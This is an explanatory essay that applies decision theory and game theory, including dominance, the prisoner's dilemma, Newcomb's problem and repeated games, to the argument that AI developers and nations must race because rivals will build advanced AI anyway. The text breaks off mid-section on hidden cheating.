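# "Someone else will build it anyway": does the argument for racing hold when rivals respond?

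## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Companies and governments that develop advanced AI often defend their pace by pointing to their rivals. Many accept that the technology is dangerous, and some would prefer everyone to slow down. But they argue that slowing down on their own would achieve nothing, or make matters worse, because someone else would build the same systems anyway, so they should continue at full speed. Decision theory and game theory both study arguments of this form, in which one option is better than another whatever anyone else does, and they provide the terms needed to test this one. The two options here are to *race*, which means developing advanced AI as fast as one can, and to *hold back*, which means pausing, delaying or slowing down.

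### A company version and a national version

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." In its safety policy of February 2026, Anthropic gave a reason to care who those others are. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones would no longer be in a position to study safety. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested around that time that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators.

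In the national version of the argument, the rival is another country, usually China. Amodei wrote that even if every company in the democratic world stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He had made the same point in an August 2025 podcast interview with John Collison, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, saying of geopolitical adversaries that "they're not going to not make the technology". The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) collected similar official statements in *Against racing to AGI*. The US government's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most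 capable humans at every kind of cognitive task.

These versions differ in the speaker's goal and in the rival. Anthropic says it worries about how safe the world will be, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the national version to be about a country's own security and prosperity. The same formal argument covers both goals, since "better" can mean whatever the actor cares about. The difference in rivals matters more. Companies in one country are subject to the same laws, and Amodei thinks a common legal framework could handle the race between companies in democracies, but he sees no meaningful way to enforce a slowdown between countries.

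Some people who accept the company version want a slowdown. In July 2026, Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework capable of slowing AI development (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone, given "intense competitive pressure", and concluded that the labs need somebody to coordinate them.

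### The steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Either our rivals will race or they will hold back.
2. If they race, we do better by racing than by holding back, because otherwise we fall behind them.
3. If they hold back, we still do better by racing, because then we get there first.
4. Whether they race or hold back does not depend on what we do.
5. So we should race.

Steps 2 and 3 together form the payoff premise, that racing is better whether or not rivals race. Step 4 is the independence premise, that one's own choice does not change what rivals do. Step 1 is a simplification, since there are several rivals and each can slow down by degrees, but this does not affect the argument yet.

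People rarely state the whole argument, and the short form is ambiguous. Someone who says "they will build it anyway" may be predicting that rivals are certain to race. In that case step 3 is unnecessary, and only the comparison in step 2 matters. Amodei's remarks about authoritarian countries are predictions of this kind. Or the speaker may have no idea what rivals will do and mean only that he can't affect it. Because this is a weaker claim about rivals, the argument also needs step 3. On either reading, the word "anyway" implies step 4.

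### Acts, states and dominance

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that decision theorists traditionally divide a choice into acts, states and outcomes. *Acts* are the agent's options, here racing and holding back. *States* are ways the world might be that affect how an act turns out, here what rivals do. *Outcomes* are the possible results, such as being the only country that raced. A decision matrix has a row for each act and a column for each state, and the number in each cell measures how good the outcome is.

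One act *strictly dominates* another if it does better in every state. It *weakly dominates* the other if it never does worse and does better in at least one state.

*Act–state independence* is the condition that the choice of act does not change how likely each state is. Let *r* be the probability that rivals race if one races, and *q* the probability that they race if one holds back. Independence then means that *r* = *q*. The flat prediction is the special case in which both equal 1. In a later chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz says that the states in any adequate decision matrix "must be independent of the acts". Without independence, an act can have the better outcome in every state and still be the worse choice, because it makes a bad state more likely.

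### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known case of strict dominance is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Any two-player game has this structure if each player ranks defecting alone first, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third, and cooperating alone last.

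Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use such a game to represent the case for racing, which they then argue against. In each cell, the first number is one's own payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **One holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **One races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, a lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the lab gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing strictly dominates because it is better whatever the rival does. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for the rival. If both race, each gets 2, but each would get 3 if both held back. The employees' petition makes sense because the same payoffs that give each lab a reason to race also give all of them a reason to want a binding agreement.

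Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying much on the numbers beyond their order, and a dominance argument needs only the order. Someone using the argument does not have to estimate how likely the rival is to race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a player in a prisoner's dilemma also does not need to know the other's payoffs to see that defecting dominates. This is probably a large part of the argument's appeal, since a government can apparently decide what to do about China without finding out what the Chinese government wants.

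The payoff premise is open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because they expect it to raise several catastrophic risks, including loss of control over AI systems and nuclear war. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader may never gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. With these numbers, they write, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance. Racing still weakly dominates by the definition above, because it ties with holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and does better if the rival races (1 against 0).

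Removing weak dominance as well requires one of two further changes to the rankings. One could rank racing alone below mutual restraint, on the ground that a lone racer still runs many of the risks. The game would then be a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race otherwise. Or one could rank a mutual race below being left behind, if one thinks human extinction is worse than domination by a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be worse, but they leave this out of their numbers. Accepting either change means rejecting the payoff premise, and someone who accepts neither still needs the independence premise to reach the conclusion.

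In the story of the robbers, each sits in isolation and must leave a note with the jailer before morning. Their choices are independent because neither can see what the other has done and respond to it. AI companies and governments can respond to each other. They read each other's announcements, test each other's products, and can change course at any time in a contest that lasts for years.

### Two claims that resemble the argument

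One is that advanced AI is technologically inevitable. Amodei writes, in the same paragraph as his remarks about rivals, that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". But even if someone is bound to build it eventually, what the leading developers do now may still affect when it arrives and who builds it, and one developer's restraint may still affect another's speed. Amodei goes on to propose that democracies deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, which he thinks would slow them by a few years and allow the democracies to build more carefully. So he thinks policy can change the pace of rivals, at least by restricting their supplies, even though he thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable.

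The other claim, about blame, is that a person does no wrong by doing what others would have done anyway. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he refuses the job someone else will take it. Politicians defend arms sales to oppressive regimes with similar reasoning, which Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls the inconsequence argument. People use this reasoning to excuse an act on the grounds that it changes nothing. The argument for racing depends on the opposite claim, that racing makes a large difference to whoever does it (2 instead of 0, or 4 instead of 3). The two arguments also make different assumptions about other people. In Glover's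 example, the other candidate gets the job only because the scientist turned it down, so the candidate's action depends on the scientist's.

Glover thought the excuse often fails on its own terms. Even if someone else takes the job, the scientist who refuses it can do more useful work, and a refusal on principle may slightly shift colleagues' attitudes. Such influences can also reinforce themselves in what he called spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, for example, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. He conceded that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, these side effects might not be enough to defeat the excuse. Rendall (2015), in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference*, later argued that an obligation can remain even when the act makes no difference. Even if rich countries' emissions leave the victims of climate change no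 worse off than they would otherwise have been, he argued, those countries benefit unjustly at the victims' expense and owe them compensation. A developer could therefore be right that racing is its best option and still owe something to the people it puts at risk.

### The premise to test

The independence premise is the one to test. Disputes over the payoffs tend to stall, because nobody can observe in advance how bad a mutual race would be or how much a lead would be worth. How rivals respond when somebody speeds up or slows down is at least partly a factual question, and there is evidence on it. Informed people also disagree about it. Amodei expects authoritarian countries to keep going whatever the democracies do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that opponents are "substantially less likely to race" if one refrains, because racing helps convince them that they must race too. They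 decline to say what one should do if an opponent is certain to race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic. When Anthropic (2026) announced its revised safety policy, it reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. That is some evidence that rivals respond to each other's safety practices, but much weaker evidence that they would match a slowdown.

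The premise is only partly factual because people can disagree about what counts as dependence. Two labs might reason so much alike that one lab's decision to race is good evidence that the other will race, even though neither influences the other. Decision theorists disagree about whether a lab should take that evidence into account when deciding, and watching the labs will not settle the disagreement.

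The factual part depends on how a given rival would respond to each act. The premise is true of a *fixed rival*, which races whatever one does. It is false of a *matching rival*, which races if one races and holds back if one holds back, and of a *replacing rival*, which races only if one holds back, like the other candidate for the weapons job. Evidence that rivals respond is therefore not by itself a reason to hold back, because a replacing rival makes the case for racing stronger.

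## When dominance reasoning fails: the independence condition

### Bombs, cigarettes and nuclear weapons

An argument with nearly the same form as the argument for racing was popular in London during the wartime bombing, as Dummett (1964) recalled in *Bringing About the Past*. When the siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter, a fatalist tells him that either a bomb will kill him or it won't. If it will, his precautions will fail, and if it won't, he doesn't need them, so he might as well stay where he is. Some Londoners applied this reasoning to individual bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or didn't.

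Staying in bed is more comfortable than sitting in a shelter whether or not you are going to be killed, so if those are the two states, staying in bed dominates. But going to the shelter changes how likely you are to be killed, and Dummett wanted to find exactly which step of the argument this undermines. He was willing to grant the fatalist's inference from "you will survive" to "you will survive even if you take no precautions". But he argued that on any reading of "if" that permits this inference, it can also be true that you will be killed if you take no precautions. Both statements can be true provided that you are in fact going to take precautions. You may be going to survive only because you are going to the shelter, so your survival does not show that the shelter was unnecessary.

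It is easy to make the same mistake at step 3 of the argument for racing. Suppose your rivals are going to hold back. They may be doing so only because you are going to hold back, and in that case it is wrong to assume that they would still hold back if you raced.

A critic can also dispute the fatalist's premises. Charlow (2020), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, notes that reasonable precautions always have some point, since they reduce risk. His own example is less open to this objection. A smoker enjoys smoking but would gladly give it up to avoid cancer. He would rather smoke if he is going to get cancer, since abstaining would gain him nothing, and he would also rather smoke if he isn't. Both preferences are genuine, yet it is clearly better for him to quit. Charlow locates the fault in how the smoker sets out the decision. The smoker uses "cancer" and "no cancer" as the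 columns of his table, but his choice to smoke or quit partly determines which column he ends up in.

The argument for racing is closer to the smoker's argument than to the fatalist's. Even if racing is better both against a rival that races and against one that holds back, the conclusion could still be wrong.

The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives a numerical version of an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A nation is choosing whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, and it knows that its rival will follow its lead. The possible states of the world are war and peace.

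| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −100 | 0 |
| **Disarm** | −50 | 50 |

War is worse if both sides have nuclear weapons, and peace is better without them, partly because of the risk of accidents. So disarming strictly dominates. But a believer in deterrence thinks the chance of war is only 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Arming then has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming has an expected value of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. Arming has the higher expected value even though it is worse both in war and in peace.

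In this example, dominance reasoning favors restraint, while the dependence of the rival's choice on ours favors having the weapons. The AI case is the reverse. Anyone who defends a nuclear arsenal as a deterrent has therefore rejected dominance reasoning about rival states, and would need a special reason to use it for AI.

How much disarming raises the chance of war also matters. If it raised the chance from 0.1 to only 0.5, disarming would be worth 0, which beats −10, and the believer in deterrence would have to disarm. The two options are equally good if disarming raises the chance to 0.6.

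### Savage, Jeffrey, and Gibbard and Harper

The statistician Leonard Savage, in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, gave each state a single probability. To find an act's *expected utility*, meaning its average value weighted by probability, he multiplied the value of each outcome by the probability of the state it belongs to and added up the results:

expected utility of A = sum over all states S of P(S) × value of (A in S)

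Because the states have the same probabilities whichever act is chosen, an act that is better in every state must rank higher. *Decision Theory* explains that Savage recognized this reasoning fails when acts affect states, so he required anyone using the method to find states that are independent of the acts. By that standard, the smoker has not yet set up a proper decision problem.

Jeffrey worried that people may be unable to find such states. In 1965 he replaced P(S) with P(S | A), the probability of the state given the act, so each act has its own probabilities. The believer in deterrence calculated this way. If acts and states are independent, P(S | A) equals P(S), so Jeffrey's method agrees with Savage's and dominance reasoning is valid.

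Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, started from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. Their causal version of expected utility therefore weights each state by a different probability, the probability that it would come about if one did the act. This makes no difference for the smoker, because smoking causes cancer and so raises both probabilities. The two methods disagree only when an act is evidence for a state without influencing it. That can happen between developers who reason alike, but the simpler case, in which rivals see what one does and react, comes first.

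### How much rivals must respond

Jeffrey's method turns the question about racing into arithmetic. Take the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above: 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. The rival races with probability *r* if one races and with probability *q* if one holds back. The expected values are:

- racing: 2*r* + 4(1 − *r*) = 4 − 2*r*
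- holding back: 0*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 3*q*

Holding back is better when 3 − 3*q* is greater than 4 − 2*r*, which means 3*q* is less than 2*r* − 1. This is impossible if *r* and *q* are equal, because *q* would have to be negative. The dominance argument therefore holds once we add its missing premise, that *r* and *q* are equal.

Holding back can be the better choice, but only if the two probabilities differ by a lot. If rivals are 90 percent likely to race when one races (*r* = 0.9), racing is worth 2.2, and holding back beats it only if *q* is below about 0.27. Even if rivals are certain to race when one races, *q* must be below one-third. If *r* is 0.5 or less, no value of *q* is low enough, because racing then has at least an even chance of earning the payoff of 4.

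Showing that rivals respond therefore invalidates the dominance proof, but racing may still be the better choice. If holding back cut the chance that rivals race from 0.9 to 0.5, the independence premise would be plainly false, and the effect would be very large by the standards of international politics. Racing would still have the higher expected payoff, at 2.2 against 1.5. Rivals could also be more likely to race when one holds back. If the chance were 0.9 when one held back and 0.5 when one raced, racing would be worth 3 and holding back 0.3.

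Without independence, the order of the payoffs no longer settles whether to race. Suppose a government considers being left behind a catastrophe and rates it at −10 instead of 0. The order of the four outcomes is the same, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with *r* at 0.9, holding back is the better choice only if *q* is below about 0.06. Suppose instead that being left behind is worth 0 and a mutual race is barely better, at 0.1. The order is still the same, but *q* need only be below about 0.84. Two people who agree on the ranking of outcomes and on how rivals will respond can therefore still disagree about what to do.

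### Redrawing the states as response rules

Savage's requirement suggests looking for states that one's choice cannot alter. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, do this for a smoker who is unsure whether smoking causes cancer. They replace the columns "cancer" and "no cancer" with "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer". Lighting a cigarette doesn't change whether smoking causes cancer, so the new columns are independent of the act, and smoking no longer dominates. As they point out, the new table doesn't settle whether to smoke, but it makes clear that the decision depends on what causes what.

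For a rival, the equivalent is its *response rule*, its full plan for what to do if one races and what to do if one holds back. Game theorists call this a strategy. With two acts on each side there are four possible rules. The rival may be fixed, matching or replacing, or it may be one that never races whatever one does. Let the probabilities of these be *a*, *c*, *s* and *n*, which add up to 1. One's own payoffs are:

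| | Fixed (*a*) | Matching (*c*) | Replacing (*s*) | Never races (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One races** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **One holds back** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

One's choice changes what a matching rival does, but not the fact that it is a matching rival. So the columns meet Savage's requirement, at least as far as cause and effect go. Racing is better in three of them and worse in the matching column, so it does not dominate. Its expected value is 2*a* + 2*c* + 4*s* + 4*n*, and that of holding back is 3*c* + 3*n*. Holding back wins if

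*c* > 2*a* + 4*s* + *n*

The number in front of each letter is what one loses by holding back against that kind of rival. Against a fixed rival one loses 2, because one gets 0 instead of 2. A replacing rival is the worst to misjudge, because one gets 0 instead of 4. Against a rival that never races, one loses only 1. Holding back against a matching rival gains 1, which has to be weighed against these losses.

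The condition is demanding because it requires a matching rival to be more likely than the other three kinds put together. The probability of a matching rival must exceed two-thirds if the only other possibility is a fixed rival, and four-fifths if the only other possibility is a replacing one. When all four kinds are possible, suppose that *a* is 0.2, *c* is 0.7, and *s* and *n* are 0.05 each. Holding back is then worth 2.25 and racing 2.2, so a 70 percent chance of a matching rival is barely enough in this case.

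This table leads to the same conclusions as the test with *r* and *q*. A rival races in response to racing if it is fixed or matching, so *r* = *a* + *c*. It races in response to restraint if it is fixed or replacing, so *q* = *a* + *s*. Therefore *r* − *q* = *c* − *s*, and independence can hold in one's own probabilities even if one is sure that the rival will react. A government that is certain China would respond to an American slowdown, but has no idea whether China would slow down too or speed up, should set *c* equal to *s*. Then *r* equals *q*, and under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs the government should race.

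If the prisoner's dilemma describes both sides' payoffs, racing dominates for the rival too, so a rival that pursues its own interests in a single round is a fixed rival. Someone who expects a matching rival must think that the rival ranks the outcomes differently, or that the two sides will meet again and can reward or punish each other's earlier choices. If neither is true, the payoffs themselves support step 4.

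### Several rivals

People usually say that *someone* else will build it, which is true if even one rival does. Suppose a developer has five capable rivals who decide independently of one another, and each would race with probability 0.3 if the developer held back. The probability that all five hold back is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the probability that at least one races is about 0.83.

This is the strongest defense of the argument for racing, and it holds even if every rival responds to what the developer does. Each of the five rivals might have a 0.9 chance of racing if the developer races and only 0.3 if it holds back. But what matters is whether at least one rival races, and holding back lowers that probability only from almost 1 to 0.83. Racing is then worth about 2 and holding back about 0.5. Holding back would be better only if it reduced each rival's chance of racing to below roughly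 8 percent. With more rivals, the chance would have to be even lower. If there were ten, each with a 0.3 chance of racing, the probability that at least one races would be 0.97.

The calculation makes two assumptions that may understate the case for restraint. The first is that the rivals decide independently. In practice they may watch one another, and companies in the same country face the same regulators. If all five always made the same choice, the chance that at least one races would fall from 0.83 to 0.3, only a little above the 0.27 limit for holding back to be worthwhile when *r* is 0.9. An agreement or law covering all of them works partly by linking their choices in this way.

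The other assumption is that one racing rival does as much damage as five. That is reasonable if any of them could take a decisive lead or build something catastrophic alone, but less so if four of the five would take years to catch up, or if the danger of a race grows with the number of racers. If each rival that races instead takes away an equal share of the payoff, then with the same probabilities holding back is worth 2.1 and racing 2.2, which nearly closes the gap. Still, a developer that wants to hold back on its own has to explain why the most reckless of its capable rivals would not carry on racing, and it isn't enough to show that the average rival has good will.

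### Developers who think alike

In all of these cases, rivals respond because they see what a developer does. Dependence can also arise when developers don't influence each other but reason alike, because they hire from the same universities, read the same research and answer to investors with the same expectations.

Philosophers discuss such cases using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to them in 1969. In Schmidtz and Wright's version, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that has been right 90 percent of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking both boxes dominates, since it adds $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque one. By Jeffrey's method, however, taking only the opaque box is worth $900,000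 and taking both is worth $101,000.

Nozick thought Jeffrey's method could go wrong when the state is already settled. Schmidtz and Wright retell his story of Joe, who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming an athlete instead would be evidence that he had escaped the disease. Nozick said choosing a career for that reason would be wild, because nothing Joe does can change who his father is.

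An *evidential* decision theorist, following Jeffrey's 1965 method, counts whatever an act is evidence for, while a *causal* decision theorist counts only what the act would bring about. Philosophers still disagree. In a 2020 survey cited in an encyclopedia article on *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 percent of professional philosophers said they would take both boxes and 31.2 percent said they would take one. *Timeless Decision Theory* points out that the people who take one box end up with the money, which is awkward for the larger group.

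Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves his thousand alone. The other prisoner takes the place of Newcomb's predictor, because a person in the same predicament is a rough replica of oneself. The replica need not be a good one, since with these sums an evidential decision theorist will leave the thousand if the chance that the two decide alike is above 0.5005.

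The stakes in the race are less lopsided, so developers have to be more alike than that. Let *p* be the probability that the rival makes the same choice as the developer, whichever it chooses. Racing is worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, and holding back is worth 3*p*. For an evidential theorist, holding back is better if *p* is above 0.8. At 0.9, holding back is worth 2.7 and racing is worth 2.2.

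A causal theorist ignores *p*. She estimates the chance *x* that the rival will race and, because her own choice cannot change it, uses the same *x* for both acts. Racing is then worth 1 + *x* more than holding back, whatever *x* is. Lewis firmly held this view. He agreed that prisoners who refuse to "rat" on a like-minded partner can expect the partner to refuse as well. But he still thought it rational to rat, however alike the two are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's.

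A like-minded rival that cannot see one's choice must be either fixed or a rival that never races, and racing is better against both. A causal theorist therefore concludes that one should race. An evidential theorist objects that one's own choice is evidence about which of these two response rules the rival follows. If so, the probabilities of the rules depend on the act, even though the act does not cause the rival to follow either rule, and dominance reasoning fails again.

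Jeffrey himself came to doubt that such cases involve a real decision. In *Decision*, he discusses two prisoners, Alma and Boris, who think alike. Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1983 that rational prisoners should cooperate because the same reasoning will guide them both, just as two bright children working on the same sum can expect to get the same answer. Jeffrey replied that the chance of Boris matching Alma will change while she deliberates, but how strongly each possible shared trait inclines them both to confess will stay constant. As Alma discovers which trait she has, she learns what Boris is likely to do, and her final choice tells her nothing more about that.

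If Jeffrey is right, the evidential argument for holding back is weaker than the 0.8 threshold makes it look. A developer that knows which way commercial pressures push it already has most of the evidence about its rivals that its own decision could provide.

The boundary between causal and evidential decision theory is disputed. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that people who follow Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory than it first appears or stop defining causal decision theory by counterfactuals. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, derives a related result. The probability that a state would follow from an act becomes equal to the probability of the state given the act once we account for how a person updates on having performed the act.

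This dispute probably matters less for AI developers than for prisoners. The number *p* covers both the probability that a rival races if one races and the probability that it holds back if one holds back. The leading developers are all racing, which suggests that the first is high but is little evidence about the second, and the case for restraint needs the second too. Developers can also see what their rivals do, so it is hard for any of them to rule out having some influence. Schmidtz and Wright think it is reasonable to use the conditional probabilities in this position, where one does not know the causal structure but one's act may affect the state. In Newcomb's problem, they would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no effect on the contents, and one box if they could not be sure.

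### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs and also argue that racing makes opponents race. The two arguments support each other, because when racing is worth less, a rival doesn't have to be as responsive for holding back to be the better choice. Applying the test with *r* and *q* to each of their matrices shows how much less responsive the rival can be. The payoffs below are in the order racing alone, both holding back, both racing, holding back alone.

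| Matrix | Payoffs | Holding back wins if | With *r* = 0.9, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 2, 0 | *q* < (2*r* − 1)/3 | 0.27 |
| Mutual race worth less | 4, 3, 1, 0 | *q* < *r* − 1/3 | 0.57 |
| Racing alone also worth less | 3, 3, 1, 0 | *q* < 2*r*/3 | 0.60 |
| Mutual restraint worth more | 3, 5, 1, 0 | *q* < 2(1 + *r*)/5 | 0.76 |

Most of the change comes from lowering the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Cutting the value of racing alone adds little when rivals are 90 percent likely to race, because a developer will seldom be racing alone. Racing is still weakly dominant in the third matrix, so it remains the better choice if rivals do not respond at all and there is any chance that they will race.

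Only the fourth matrix removes both kinds of dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which puts it above racing alone and makes the game a trust dilemma. Holding back is then better even if rivals don't respond to it, as long as the chance that they race is below two-thirds. A rival with the same payoffs now does best by racing against a racer and holding back against someone who holds back, so it has a reason to be a matching rival, which it lacked in the prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival is certain to race, racing is still better, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0.

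The case against dominance therefore depends on valuing mutual restraint at 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this value by saying that deterrence and cooperation would both limit the risks of AI, and that cooperation might also make war less likely. By cooperation they mean measures such as joint work on safety techniques, rules on testing, ways to verify that each side is complying, and penalties such as economic sanctions for violations. Two countries that slowed down separately would get few of these benefits. The 5 is therefore the value of a working agreement, and they leave open how likely one is. Someone who thinks an agreement is out of reach has reason to put mutual restraint back at 3, and then racing weakly dominates again.

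### Why racing might make opponents race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a response mainly because racing changes what rivals believe. It may convince them that they must race too, and lead them to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is not feasible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident of this effect on beliefs than of the real incentives, which depend on how bad a mutual race would be. In 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI was already under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, skilled people still moved between leading labs and countries, and many developers of leading models let anyone download them. If no race had begun, they argued, treating one as inevitable risked starting it.

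This is a good reason to think that *r* is higher than *q*, but it does not show by how much. A drop from 0.9 to 0.5 would fit their prediction of a substantial effect. That drop would justify holding back in any of their three revised matrices, but it would be far too small in the original one. The argument also applies better at the start of a race than in the middle. A country that has not yet decided to race may well follow others, but one that has already built the data centers and concluded that its safety depends on winning may see a rival's pause as an opportunity. It would then be a replacing rival, even if it might have been a matching one a few years earlier. Evidence from 2025 that nobody was racing is therefore of limited help in deciding what to do once a race is under way.

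Their other reason is that a country that is not racing has further ways to stop an opponent from racing. One is deterrence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that states threaten to disable any project aimed at superintelligent AI, using covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether this is wise. It might lead to nuclear escalation, and they expect it to delay progress rather than halt it, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do without huge data centers that an enemy could target. They have more faith in cooperation, and note that rivals cooperated a good deal during the Cold War.

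This second reason adds options to the comparison. A country could slow down while threatening sabotage or offering a treaty with inspections, and *q* could then be much lower than if it only slowed down. A government that compares only "race" with "slow down alone" leaves out the kinds of restraint that rivals are most likely to respond well to. The sabotage threat supports the case against racing less than the treaty offer does, though, because a country that is racing can also threaten sabotage. It is harder to offer mutual limits while racing, since the rival can see that the country making the offer has not slowed down.

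## Reciprocity, signals and norms in game theory

If the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma choose only once, a self-interested rival has no reason to respond to restraint. When they choose repeatedly, as AI developers do, restraint could change a rival's conduct in three ways. The rival may hold back too, to avoid setting off a new race. It may learn from the other side's restraint that it has less to fear than it thought. Or it may adopt a practice because enough others have.

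### Restraint and the threat of a new race

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. Each follows the grim strategy, holding back until the other races and then racing forever. Let *δ* (delta) be the weight a developer gives to a payoff one round away, compared with the same payoff today. A payoff two rounds away then has a weight of *δ*², and so on.

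A developer that keeps holding back gets 3 in every round. One that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. Since 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … adds up to 1/(1 − *δ*), the two plans are worth:

- holding back: 3/(1 − *δ*)
- cheating: 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives 3 and 4 − 2*δ*, so holding back is at least as good as cheating if *δ* is at least 1/2. Cheating gains 1 now but loses 1 in each later round, and those losses outweigh the gain if the developer cares enough about the future.

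*δ* reflects both patience and, if the contest might end after any round, the chance that it continues. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* treats *δ* as that chance alone, which makes the expected number of rounds 1/(1 − *δ*). A perfectly patient developer therefore needs to expect at least two rounds.

Economists know this condition from research on tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same threshold of 1/2 for two firms that share a market. It adds that retaliation must hurt the cheater enough to deter cheating, and that the other firm must still want to retaliate after the cheating. A return to racing easily meets the second requirement, because racing is the best reply to a racer. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a threat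 of this kind as "no more than a communication of one's own incentives". A threat to sabotage a rival's data centers would be harder to believe, since carrying it out could hurt both sides.

With other payoffs, the threshold for *δ* is the gain from cheating on mutual restraint divided by the difference between the payoffs from racing alone and from a mutual race. If a mutual race is worth only 1, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, the threshold falls to 1/3. A larger payoff from cheating raises it. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an example in which a lone cheater gets 10, while each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. The threshold for the grim strategy is then 7/9.

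The payoff for being left behind does not affect the threshold, because neither developer expects to be left behind while both follow the strategy. That payoff matters as soon as either developer doubts that the other will follow the strategy.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever either. If the developers race for just two rounds after a violation and then return to restraint, a developer that cheats gains 1 at first and then loses 1 in each of the next two rounds. That deters any developer whose *δ* is at least about 0.62. With three rounds of racing, the threshold falls to 0.54, so a short race deters almost as well as an endless one.

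When the game is repeated, racing is no longer a dominant strategy. A patient developer does better by holding back if its rival follows the grim strategy, but by racing if its rival always races. Two developers that always race are still behaving rationally, since neither gains by stopping alone. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same point about firms, which may keep competing fiercely even where they could have kept prices high. The condition on *δ* shows when existing restraint can last, but not how to end a race that has already begun.

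### Secret progress and decisive leads

So far, each developer has found out after one round whether the other cheated. Suppose instead that cheating stays hidden for *L* rounds. The cheater gets 4 in each of those rounds and 2 from then on, which after multiplying by 1 − *δ* comes to 4 − 2*δ*^*L*. Restraint still comes to 3. So restraint holds only if

*δ*^*L* ≥ 1/2

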